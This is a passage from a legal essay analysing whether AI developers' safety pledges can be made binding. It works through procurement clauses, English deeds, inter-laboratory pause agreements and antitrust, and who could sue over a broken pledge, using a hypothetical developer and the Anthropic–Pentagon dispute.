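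Two federal purchasing directives from 2025 are more forceful, but neither told agencies to make vendors follow their own safety frameworks. An executive order in July told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that lost its contract for breaking that term and failing to correct the problem would have to pay for the model's removal. A White House budget office memorandum in April told agencies to seek terms on matters such as testing, the use of government data and notice of new AI features. Still, the executive order shows that the government can include a promise about a model's behaviour in an ordinary purchase, with a penalty for breach.

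On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. A developer that accepts such a clause gives up the right to forbid lawful uses that it considers unsafe.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic refused to accept that language. In July 2025 the department had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technological way to enforce it and could not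 directly see how the department used its models.

These restrictions were promises by the users to the developer, the reverse of Larkfield's pledge. The same contract rules apply to both, and breaches of either are hard to detect. Anthropic could not easily have discovered that a user had broken the restrictions, just as a ministry without audit rights could not easily discover Larkfield's score.

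In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare, two uses it thought its models could not perform safely. The two sides exchanged draft contract language for months. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

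Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company. The department made a formal determination on 3 March and cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order in which the judges traced the determination to Anthropic's refusal "to contractually authorize" the two uses.

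Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had acted under two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin ruled largely in the company's favour on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused one of the statutes. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk covered by that law (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach".

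On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought the full court would likely agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

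The courts have been deciding what the government may do to a company that rejects its terms, not whether a contract can include a safety restriction. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose another vendor. A rehearing could therefore remove the penalty without restoring Anthropic's contract or giving it the right to insist on the two restrictions in a new one.

The department's supporters raise a fair point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander needs to know whether a system will be available. Larkfield's promise to filter its own models before release would not create that uncertainty, because it restricts the seller without limiting the buyer's operations. But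 even a buyer that loses nothing by such a promise may see little reason to ask for it.

### What a purchase cannot reach

Most buyers have little incentive to bargain for safety beyond their own use of a product. A hospital that wants summaries of medical records will negotiate over price, privacy and reliability. If it also asks Larkfield to restrict models that the hospital will never use, it uses some of its bargaining power on something that mainly benefits other people. Every other customer can reason the same way. Governments have more reason to care about the public, but the department buying the software may have no responsibility for biological risk.

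A buyer may also be reluctant to use its rights. If the ministry terminates Larkfield's licence, it loses its planning system and has to find another. The Defense Department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Judge Lin found that it kept pursuing a contract with the company immediately after announcing the ban. Larkfield's lawyers will know when a customer depends too heavily on the product to leave. The ministry can also waive a breach or settle quietly, and the public will usually have no right to object, because normally only the parties can enforce a contract.

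The promise normally lasts only as long as the contract. When the ministry's two-year contract ends, Larkfield can release an unfiltered model the next day unless the parties agreed that the promise would last longer. Larkfield would want to be paid for that extension. US government contracts usually allow the agency to cancel for its own convenience, so a new administration may end both the contract and the pledge early.

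Public buyers face a further limit because procurement law restricts demands that have little to do with the purchase. In *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), a Dutch province was buying coffee machines and their ingredients. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that the province could in principle reward fair-trade products, but held that it should not have required suppliers to meet general standards of "socially responsible business". Similarly, under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public body may set conditions about how a supplier carries out the contract, but should not require the supplier to have a particular corporate responsibility policy. A safety framework that covers all of a developer's models looks a lot like such a policy.

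British law has moved away from the EU rules since Brexit, but the Procurement Act 2023 still requires the criteria for choosing a supplier to relate to the subject matter of the contract. The ministry could easily justify tests of the model that will sort its planning applications. To justify extending the tests to "every model it releases", the ministry might argue that a supplier could face an emergency ban for releasing dangerous models, and that a ban would interrupt the planning service. A losing bidder could reply that this connection is too remote, and no reported case appears to settle the matter.

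In the United States, federal agencies may include restrictive conditions only to the extent that their needs require or another law allows. A public health agency buying a model for work on pathogens could meet that standard more easily than an office buying software to sort forms. A national laboratory that lets Larkfield train a model on its supercomputer could also meet it more easily, because the pledge would concern the model the laboratory was helping to make.

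## How could a developer bind itself without selling anything?

A procurement deal requires a buyer willing to bargain for the safety promise, but Larkfield could also bind itself without a buyer. In England it could sign a deed. Elsewhere it could rely on a token payment, a special statute or a legal system that enforces some promises made for nothing in return. It could also exchange promises with its competitors, though competition law might make that agreement void.

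No AI developer appears to have used any of these methods to make its safety framework binding.

### The English deed

A deed is a document that its maker executes with set formalities. For a company, the rules come mainly from two statutes, passed in 1989 and 2006:

1. The document must make clear that it is meant to be a deed, usually by saying so.
2. The company must execute it. Two directors can sign, or a director and the company secretary, or one director in front of a witness who also signs. The company can use a seal instead.
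3. The company must deliver it, which means showing that it intends the deed to bind it. The law presumes delivery when a company executes a deed, unless there are signs to the contrary.

A deed can be delivered without being handed over. In *Xenos v Wickham* (1867), the House of Lords held that an insurance company was bound by a ship's policy that it had executed but kept in its own office. Larkfield is a Delaware corporation, but English regulations let a foreign company execute a deed through anyone who has authority to act for it under its home law.

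English courts enforced sealed promises long before they developed the doctrine of consideration, and they never applied it to deeds. In *Cannon v Hartley* (1949), a father had promised in a deed of separation to settle part of a future inheritance on his wife and daughter. When the money came, he refused. The daughter had given him nothing for the promise, but she was a party to the deed and won damages.

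A deed poll is a deed made by one party alone. People who did not sign it can enforce it if it names them or describes them clearly enough, a rule that goes back at least to *Sunderland Marine Insurance v Kearney* (1851). Companies that issue bonds under English law routinely sign a deed poll in favour of whoever holds the bonds through a clearing system, without knowing who those people will be.

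Larkfield could therefore sign a one-page deed in January that says, "Larkfield promises the Institute that until 31 December 2028 it will not release any model that scores above 50 on the attached test until a filter screens its answers and an outside laboratory has approved the filter." The promise would be legally binding without the Institute paying, signing or relying on anything, so Larkfield would break it by releasing the September model.

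Larkfield could also give rights to a class of people, such as everyone it employs on the day of a release. A promise to "humanity" would be much riskier to draft, because a court has to be able to tell whom the company meant to give rights to, and Larkfield's lawyers would probably not accept several billion possible claimants.

A deed, like a procurement contract, does not make vague wording any stricter.

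### What the Windfall Clause would need

Lawyers have worked through these questions for a different AI pledge. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer would promise to give away a share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. John Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* examines how English law would treat such a promise. He wrote this long analysis in 2022 and set it aside the following year.

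Bridge was not worried about consideration. The body receiving the promise could make a small payment or help the developer with its other charitable giving, and either would be enough in English law. Alternatively, the developer could sign a deed. He recommended doing both, partly as insurance in case one failed. There was also a more technical reason, which is that English courts will not normally order someone to perform a promise for the benefit of a person who gave nothing for it, even if the promise is in a deed. (He thought the remedies for breach were the clause's most serious weakness, whatever its form.)

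He also worried about loopholes, since a developer might move its most valuable AI system to another company in the same group, and English courts tend to read duties of good faith narrowly. He advised drafters to state the agreement's purpose at the start and to expressly forbid specific evasions. Larkfield's deed has the same gap because it covers only models that Larkfield itself releases. It should also cover models released by any company that Larkfield controls or transfers the technology to.

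The Windfall Clause is a promise to pay money, but Bridge's reasoning about form applies equally to a promise to withhold a model.

### A dollar, a seal or a statute

A token payment is less reliable in the United States. In *Schnell v Nell* (1861), a widower promised $600 to three people his late wife had wanted to benefit. He made the promise in return for one cent and for other reasons, including his love for her. Indiana's highest court refused to enforce it because the cent was plainly nominal.

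The American Law Institute once treated a promise made in exchange for a token payment as binding, but it generally no longer does. In an example from its first Restatement, published in 1932, a father who wants to bind himself to give land to his son agrees to sell it to him for a dollar, and the promise is binding. In the second Restatement, a father agrees to buy a nearly worthless book from his son for $1,000, when both know the purchase is a pretence, and there is no consideration. The second Restatement makes exceptions for options and guarantees, which can be binding if the promisor states in writing that it received something, but a safety pledge is neither.

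If the Institute paid Larkfield one dollar for its promise, an American judge could dismiss the payment as a sham. Larkfield would do better to ask for something it wanted, such as a yearly review of its filters, because that would satisfy the bargain test.

Pennsylvania offers a simpler route. Under its Uniform Written Obligations Act of 1927, a signed written promise does not fail for lack of consideration if the writing also states that the signer intends to be legally bound. The treatise writer Samuel Williston drafted the act as a model for the whole country, but only Pennsylvania and Utah adopted it, and Utah later repealed it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court limited the act in *Socko v Mid-Atlantic Systems* (2015), holding that an employer could not use it to impose a non-competition agreement on an existing employee without giving him something new in return.

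That decision rested on the courts' long-standing dislike of restraints on employees, so it probably would not stop a university in Pittsburgh from enforcing a written safety promise. Larkfield and the university would choose Pennsylvania law in the document. The university's location should give a California court the connection it needs to respect that choice.

The sealed contract was once the American equivalent of the deed, but most states have reduced or removed the seal's effect. California's Civil Code abolishes all distinctions between sealed and unsealed documents, and a New York statute has a similar effect. In Delaware a seal still matters, mainly because it can give a claimant twenty years to sue, but it may not make a promise given for nothing enforceable. For Larkfield, which has an office in London, an English deed with an English-law clause would be safer than a seal.

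### Scotland, France and Germany

Scots law has no doctrine of consideration, and it enforces a promise even if nobody has accepted it. A promise made for nothing in return normally has to be in writing and signed, but one made in the course of business does not, so Larkfield's website pledge could, in principle, bind it in Scotland as it stands.

The difficulty would be showing that the developer intended to bind itself. In *Regus (Maxim) v Bank of Scotland* (2013), a bank wrote to a tenant confirming that it held money to cover the landlord's contribution to fitting out an office. The landlord's funding collapsed, and the tenant sued the bank, relying on the letter. Scotland's appeal court held that the bank had not promised to pay. A safety framework that is addressed to nobody and reserves the right to revise it would face the same objection. Scottish courts would also apply Scots law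 only if it governed the pledge, and nothing about Larkfield connects it to Scotland.

French law does not require consideration either, although a promise of a gift ordinarily needs a notary. French courts have also been willing to enforce promises described as moral. In a 2007 case, the clothing company Camaïeu had promised not to copy the products of a competitor, Créations Nelson, but had called the undertaking purely moral. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, held that Camaïeu had shown a clear and deliberate will to bind itself. President Trump's phrase "morally binding" would therefore be a weaker defence in France than in England. But Camaïeu had written to one company about a specific dispute, and the court did not decide what a policy published to the world would mean.

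Unlike Scots law, Germany's civil code requires a contract between two consenting sides for a promise to be binding, unless a statute says otherwise. One exception is a publicly offered reward, which someone who does the required act can claim even without having known of it. That would not help a reader of Larkfield's framework, who has no act to perform. A promise of a gift needs a notary, but a promise to withhold a model may not count as a gift, because Larkfield would not be handing over any of its property. If Larkfield made such a promise to an institute in Berlin and the institute accepted, the promise might be enforceable without payment, provided that both meant the agreement to be legally binding.

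### Promises exchanged between developers

Two developers can bind each other by exchanging promises, without money or special formalities. Suppose Larkfield tells its closest competitor, Ashdown, "If you promise not to release a model scoring above 50 without an approved filter, we promise the same," and Ashdown agrees in writing. Each promise is consideration for the other. Ashdown also has to accept the same delay as Larkfield, a benefit Larkfield could not get from a deed.

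In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic addressed the same problem without asking for a promise in return. An appendix describes what the company will do in three situations:

- If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
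- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

It defines a highly capable model, for now, as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

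Anthropic's competitors can satisfy some of these conditions, but that does not make the appendix an exchange. The first situation depends on competitors being behind, and no competitor would fall behind as a favour to Anthropic. In the second, a competitor might improve its protections partly because Anthropic has said it will do the same, and the appendix expresses the hope that such commitments will help avoid a "race to the bottom". That hope is the best sign that Anthropic wanted to induce competitors to do something. But Anthropic did not ask any competitor to act or promise in return, and it left itself to judge whether the evidence was strong enough.

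The Anthropic Institute came closer to making an offer when it wrote, in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A competitor could hardly accept that, because "we expect that we would" is a prediction.

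In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a real contract between laboratories. Each would accept an independent supervisor with an employee's access and the power to stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

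The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so the first to sign would not have to slow down alone. Treaties often work this way, taking effect after enough countries ratify them. Contract law allows such a condition, and the signatories' promises to one another would serve as consideration.

The proposal's historical model is the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory facing a stop that would set it back years could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers should make supervision a condition of doing business, and they think durable oversight will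 eventually need a statute.

All the signatories might also want to drop the agreement at the same time. If Larkfield and Ashdown both had profitable models ready, they could simply agree to release each other from their promises. They could prevent this by also making the promises by deed to an outside institute, whose consent they would then need too.

### The competition-law objection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, including most agreements to limit output. A court will not enforce an illegal restraint, so a pact between Larkfield and Ashdown could be unenforceable and also expose them to fines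 or damages.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed in 2023, in which developers pause work on a type of model when a test shows it to be dangerous. The risk grows with the degree of commitment:

| Version of the scheme | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
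| Developers contract with one another to pause | Considerable risk of automatic illegality |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts its rivals |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

He notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitment, verification and consequences for defection, are also evidence of an agreement that may be unlawful.

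Safety may not be an acceptable excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might treat catastrophic risks to the public differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

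OpenAI's charter shows how one company's pledge could turn into an agreement. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance. Felstead thinks the result could be an unlawful restriction on output.

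Developers already face a lawsuit over their public statements. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei published his September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own.

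In their complaint, the plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no internal documents and relies on executives' statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence proves that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. There appears to have been no ruling on the merits yet.

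The plaintiffs use the terms "offer" and "acceptance", but an agreement under the Sherman Act does not have to be a valid contract. A shared understanding can be enough, even without consideration or any intention to be legally bound. The companies could therefore be liable for making an agreement that none of them could have enforced against the others.

British law is broader in some ways. A "concerted practice" between competitors can be unlawful even if they never formally agree, and Bridge warns that a company's public announcement might contribute to one if it makes rivals more certain of what the company will do. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to ten per cent of their worldwide turnover, and the unlawful arrangement is void. He adds that a developer might welcome that result and accept the fine in order to escape its promise.

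Bridge nevertheless thought competition law was unlikely to defeat the Windfall Clause. He advised developers who signed it not to publicise doing so or urge competitors to join, but that advice is hard to follow when making a public safety pledge. Developers could also rely on an exemption for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and do not eliminate competition. He found that the British authority read "progress" narrowly. The authority has since taken a broader approach to climate agreements, but a pause in AI development would still be hard to fit within the exemption.

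The best reply to the objection depends on what the developers promise. An agreement to slow all progress looks like a restriction on output, but an agreement to put an approved biological filter on dangerous models looks more like a product-safety standard, which American courts usually judge under the rule of reason. Courts also check that the standard was set fairly. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court let the liability verdict against one of them stand. Larkfield and Ashdown would face less legal risk if an independent body wrote the test and approved the filters.

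They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed unnamed competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption for AI safety, but many wanted guidance of this kind. The practising lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

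A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

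None of this should stop Larkfield from signing a deed by itself, at least if it has reached no understanding with its competitors. The American objection is to agreements between rivals, and a deed in favour of a testing institute is not one.

### How British takeover promises became enforceable

Companies bidding for British businesses used to make public promises much like safety pledges. During its takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury, the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep open a factory near Bristol that Cadbury had planned to close. Within days of winning control in February 2010, Kraft announced the closure. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft for making the statement without a reasonable basis.

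In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca. It made commitments to the British government for at least five years, including completing a planned research centre in Cambridge and keeping a fifth of the combined company's research staff in the United Kingdom. It reserved the right to change these commitments, consistent with its directors' duties, if circumstances changed significantly. Members of Parliament doubted that anyone could enforce the commitments, and the bid failed.

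The Panel then changed its rules, effective January 2015, so that a bidder must choose between two kinds of statement. A "post-offer intention statement" must be accurate and have a reasonable basis when the bidder makes it, but the bidder can later change its mind and explain why. A "post-offer undertaking" is binding for a stated period. The bidder must consult the Panel beforehand, describe the statement as an undertaking, and set out any exceptions prominently. The terms must be precise enough for an outsider to assess and cannot depend on the directors' judgment. The Panel can appoint an independent supervisor to check compliance and can ask a court to enforce the promise.

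The Japanese company SoftBank used the new procedure when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. It undertook to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. The Panel's rules made these promises binding without anyone having to give consideration for them.

The rules also largely remove the uncertainty over verbs such as "will" and "expect", because bidders have to say which kind of promise they are making. A regulator could require AI developers to do the same in their frameworks, while still leaving them free to make no binding promises. Larkfield's pledge would nearly meet the Panel's standard of precision, while a promise to keep risks "sufficiently minimized" would not. The comparison is imperfect because the Panel supervises a short contest in which the bidder badly wants shareholders to accept its offer, whereas a developer can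 publish a framework at any time and no equivalent body has to approve the wording.

### Has a developer that signs no deed chosen not to be bound?

A developer that has not signed a deed may not want to be bound, since deeds are so easy to make, but there are other possible explanations. The inference has some force for large companies with expert lawyers and offices in London, which regularly sign deeds for property and finance. It is stronger for companies that have signed documents expressly denying legal effect, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in their British memoranda.

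One objection to signing a deed is that the science keeps changing. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe what a convincing safety argument would have to establish. If Larkfield's test measured the wrong thing, a deed could force it to withhold a harmless model while leaving it free to release a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to put a whole framework into a ten-year deed, but a weaker reason not to sign a one-year deed or one that lets an independent panel replace the test.

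Directors' duties are a less convincing excuse. In English law, directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success. Bridge points out that judges rarely second-guess such decisions, and quotes Lord Eldon's refusal in 1812 to take over "the Management of every Playhouse and Brewhouse in the Kingdom". A board could reasonably think that a binding pledge would win goodwill, attract researchers and reduce political risk. Bridge's argument was easier to make for the Windfall Clause because the clause would probably never cost the company anything, whereas Larkfield might have to give up a product within months.

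Directors can lawfully commit a company to a promise that they later regret. In *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates* (1992), the club's directors had promised to support a property developer's plans for its ground in return for substantial payments to the club. The Court of Appeal held that directors can commit themselves to future conduct if they honestly believe at the time that the deal benefits the company. Delaware's courts also give boards wide discretion over business decisions. Anthropic would find it especially hard to argue that its directors' duties rule out a binding safety promise, because it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

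A developer may also fear that less careful competitors will overtake it, which is the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its general pledge to pause. That fear supports the inference that the developer does not want to be bound, but it does not suggest bad faith. Other explanations are more mundane. American lawyers seldom use deeds, it may be unclear who should receive the promise, and perhaps nobody has asked for one.

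Changing science and competition are good reasons not to sign a deed about when to pause development, but they hardly explain why a company would not sign one promising to publish a risk report every six months or not to punish employees who report safety breaches. If a developer has publicly made such a promise and expects to keep it whatever its rivals do, a deed would add little burden beyond the risk of being sued.

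A testing institute could find out more by sending Larkfield a one-page deed that contains only the company's January sentence, expires after a year and allows an independent panel to change the test. Larkfield might sign it, or propose a different test or a shorter period. If Larkfield refused every version, it would be much harder to believe that the company had never thought of binding itself.

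## Who could sue over a broken pledge, and what would a court order?

Suppose Larkfield has made its promise binding, either in its £4 million contract with the ministry or in a deed in favour of the testing institute, and then releases the September model anyway. Most people endangered by the release still cannot sue, and those who can may recover very little. The rules on who can sue and what they can recover are well established in England and the United States, but no court appears to have applied them to a developer's safety promise, so the outcomes for Larkfield are predictions.

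### Who can sue?

Under the English doctrine of privity, normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The ministry can sue on its contract, and the institute can sue on a deed in its favour. A Londoner who fears a biological attack can't sue on either, however much she would benefit if Larkfield kept its promises.

The main exception is the UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. It lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly gives them that right, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on them, unless in the second case the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. Either way, the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. An outsider who qualifies can get any remedy that a party could.

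The Londoner's claim would fail because the ministry's contract does not identify her. She would need a clause such as "any resident of the United Kingdom may enforce Schedule 4", and Larkfield would be very unlikely to agree to one. Commercial lawyers routinely exclude outsiders' rights under the Act.

A more realistic option is for the ministry and Larkfield to name the testing institute as someone who may enforce the promise. The ministry might hesitate to sue because it depends on Larkfield's planning software, but the institute does not depend on that software. Once the institute has told Larkfield that it accepts the benefit, the ministry and Larkfield generally cannot cancel or change the term without the institute's consent, unless the contract lets them.

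American courts let a contract's "intended" beneficiaries sue, but not its "incidental" ones. Under section 302 of the Restatement, whether someone is an intended beneficiary depends mainly on whether the parties meant to give that person the benefit of the promise, and whether a right to sue would carry out their intention. *Broadcast Contracting* (Geis 2012) describes a souvenir shop that was plainly an incidental beneficiary. In 1982 a referee's disputed call cost the University of Iowa's basketball team a game, and the shop unsuccessfully claimed nearly $200,000 in lost sales for breach of the referee's contract with the league.

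Geis also points out that a company can use this doctrine deliberately, binding itself to a large group of outsiders through a contract with one willing partner. Larkfield could give enforceable rights to all its employees by putting a clause in its contract with an auditor. Geis argues that courts should recognise outsiders' rights only if the parties explicitly granted them.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers in countries including China, Bangladesh and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart. In its supply contracts, Wal-Mart had included a code of conduct on matters such as pay, hours and child labour, and stated that it "will undertake affirmative measures" to monitor compliance. The workers alleged that only 8 per cent of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that Wal-Mart's inspectors faced pressure to produce good reports.

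The court upheld the dismissal of their case before trial. It held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised to use it. The suppliers had promised Wal-Mart that conditions would be decent, so the workers could not sue Wal-Mart for breaking that promise. By the same reasoning, a member of the public could not sue the ministry for failing to audit Larkfield. The decision is less useful to Larkfield, because the court did not rule on whether the workers could have sued the suppliers.

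Contracts with governments raise a special problem, since nearly all of them are supposed to benefit the public. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a company that had contracted with a city to supply water to its fire hydrants failed to supply enough during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. Cardozo held that the warehouse's owner could not sue on the city's contract.

Similarly, under section 313 of the Restatement, a company that promises a government to do something for the public is not normally liable to members of the public for harm caused by its failure to do so. It can be liable if the contract provides for that, or if the government would itself have been liable to them and a direct suit is consistent with the contract and the law that authorised it. Even if the 2026 accord were a contract, this rule would probably prevent an injured member of the public from claiming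 damages under it.

Clinics for poor patients lost for a different reason in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). A federal statute caps the prices that drug companies may charge such clinics, and companies join the scheme by signing a standard agreement with the government. Santa Clara County, which ran several clinics, alleged that nine companies had overcharged. The agreements named the clinics as recipients of the discount but only repeated the companies' duties under the statute. Congress had given the clinics no right to sue under the statute, so the Court did not let them enforce the same duties by suing on the agreements.

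A developer could use the same argument if its agreement with a federal agency merely repeated a statutory duty to follow a safety framework. The argument would be weaker if the agency had negotiated a stricter promise. Mullenix (2011), in *Opinion Analysis*, expected the Court's decision to have limited value as a precedent beyond its facts. The Court also left open whether an agency can authorise outsiders to sue, so an agency that wants a testing institute to be able to enforce a safety term should say so in the contract.

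### What has the ministry lost?

Damages in English contract law are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. As Connellan (2025) explains in *Global Damages*, the loss must be of a kind that was "not unlikely" when the parties made the contract, and the claimant must take reasonable steps to reduce it.

Suppose that building a filter and getting it approved would have taken three months, and that Larkfield made an extra £40 million by not waiting. The ministry pays a laboratory £60,000 to check that its own system is safe, and that is probably its whole loss. It cannot reclaim the £4 million licence fee, because the planning service it paid for still works perfectly.

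If the ministry ends the contract, it may have to pay £500,000 more for a replacement, and it might not recover that either. Under *Financings v Baldock* (1963), someone who uses an express clause to end a contract over a lesser breach can generally claim only for losses up to the date it ends. The ministry's lawyers should therefore include a term in the contract that lets it recover replacement costs.

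A claim to Larkfield's profits would be worth much more. *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) concerned a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and published his memoirs in breach of a promise not to disclose official information. The government could not prove any financial loss, but the House of Lords awarded it the money the publisher still owed him. Lord Nicholls said such awards were exceptional, and that a useful question was whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. A government that had bargained for protection against biological weapons would have an unusually good argument for the £40 million, but later courts have applied *Blake* sparingly.

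If someone used the model to start an epidemic that cost the country £200 billion, most of that loss would fall on people who could not sue on the ministry's contract. To recover its own share, the ministry would have to prove that the attacker could not have started the epidemic without the model. Larkfield would argue that a third party's crime broke the chain of causation, but that argument is weak when the promise was meant to prevent such a crime.

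The contract would probably also cap Larkfield's liability, perhaps at a multiple of the fee. Even without a cap, a company with £15 billion in assets could pay at most 7.5 per cent of the total. The threat of damages above £15 billion gives such a company no further reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

### Could a court stop the release?

When damages would be inadequate, a court can order the defendant to do what it promised, which is called specific performance, or issue an injunction forbidding it to break its promise.

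In *Beswick v. Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after the merchant died. The nephew paid her once and then stopped. She could not sue in her own name, though she probably could now under the 1999 Act, but she could sue on behalf of her husband's estate. The nephew argued that the estate had lost nothing and should get only 40 shillings in damages. Lord Reid thought that result would be "grossly unjust", and the House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep paying the widow.

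Much like the estate, the ministry has bargained for something that mainly benefits other people. But a judge may find it much harder to check safety measures than to check whether someone has paid £5. In *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket company reopen a loss-making shop, although the company's lease required it to keep the shop open. According to The Independent's law report, the reason courts most often give for refusing to make someone run a business is that they would have to supervise it constantly. The parties might keep returning to court to argue about whether the company had complied, and punishment for contempt of court is a clumsy way to settle such arguments.

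An order to "maintain robust safeguards" would raise the same difficulty. Larkfield's promise is much easier to supervise, because a judge only has to check whether the model is available and whether the laboratory has approved its filter. It is also a promise not to do something, and English courts have readily granted injunctions against breaking such promises since *Doherty v Allman* (1878).

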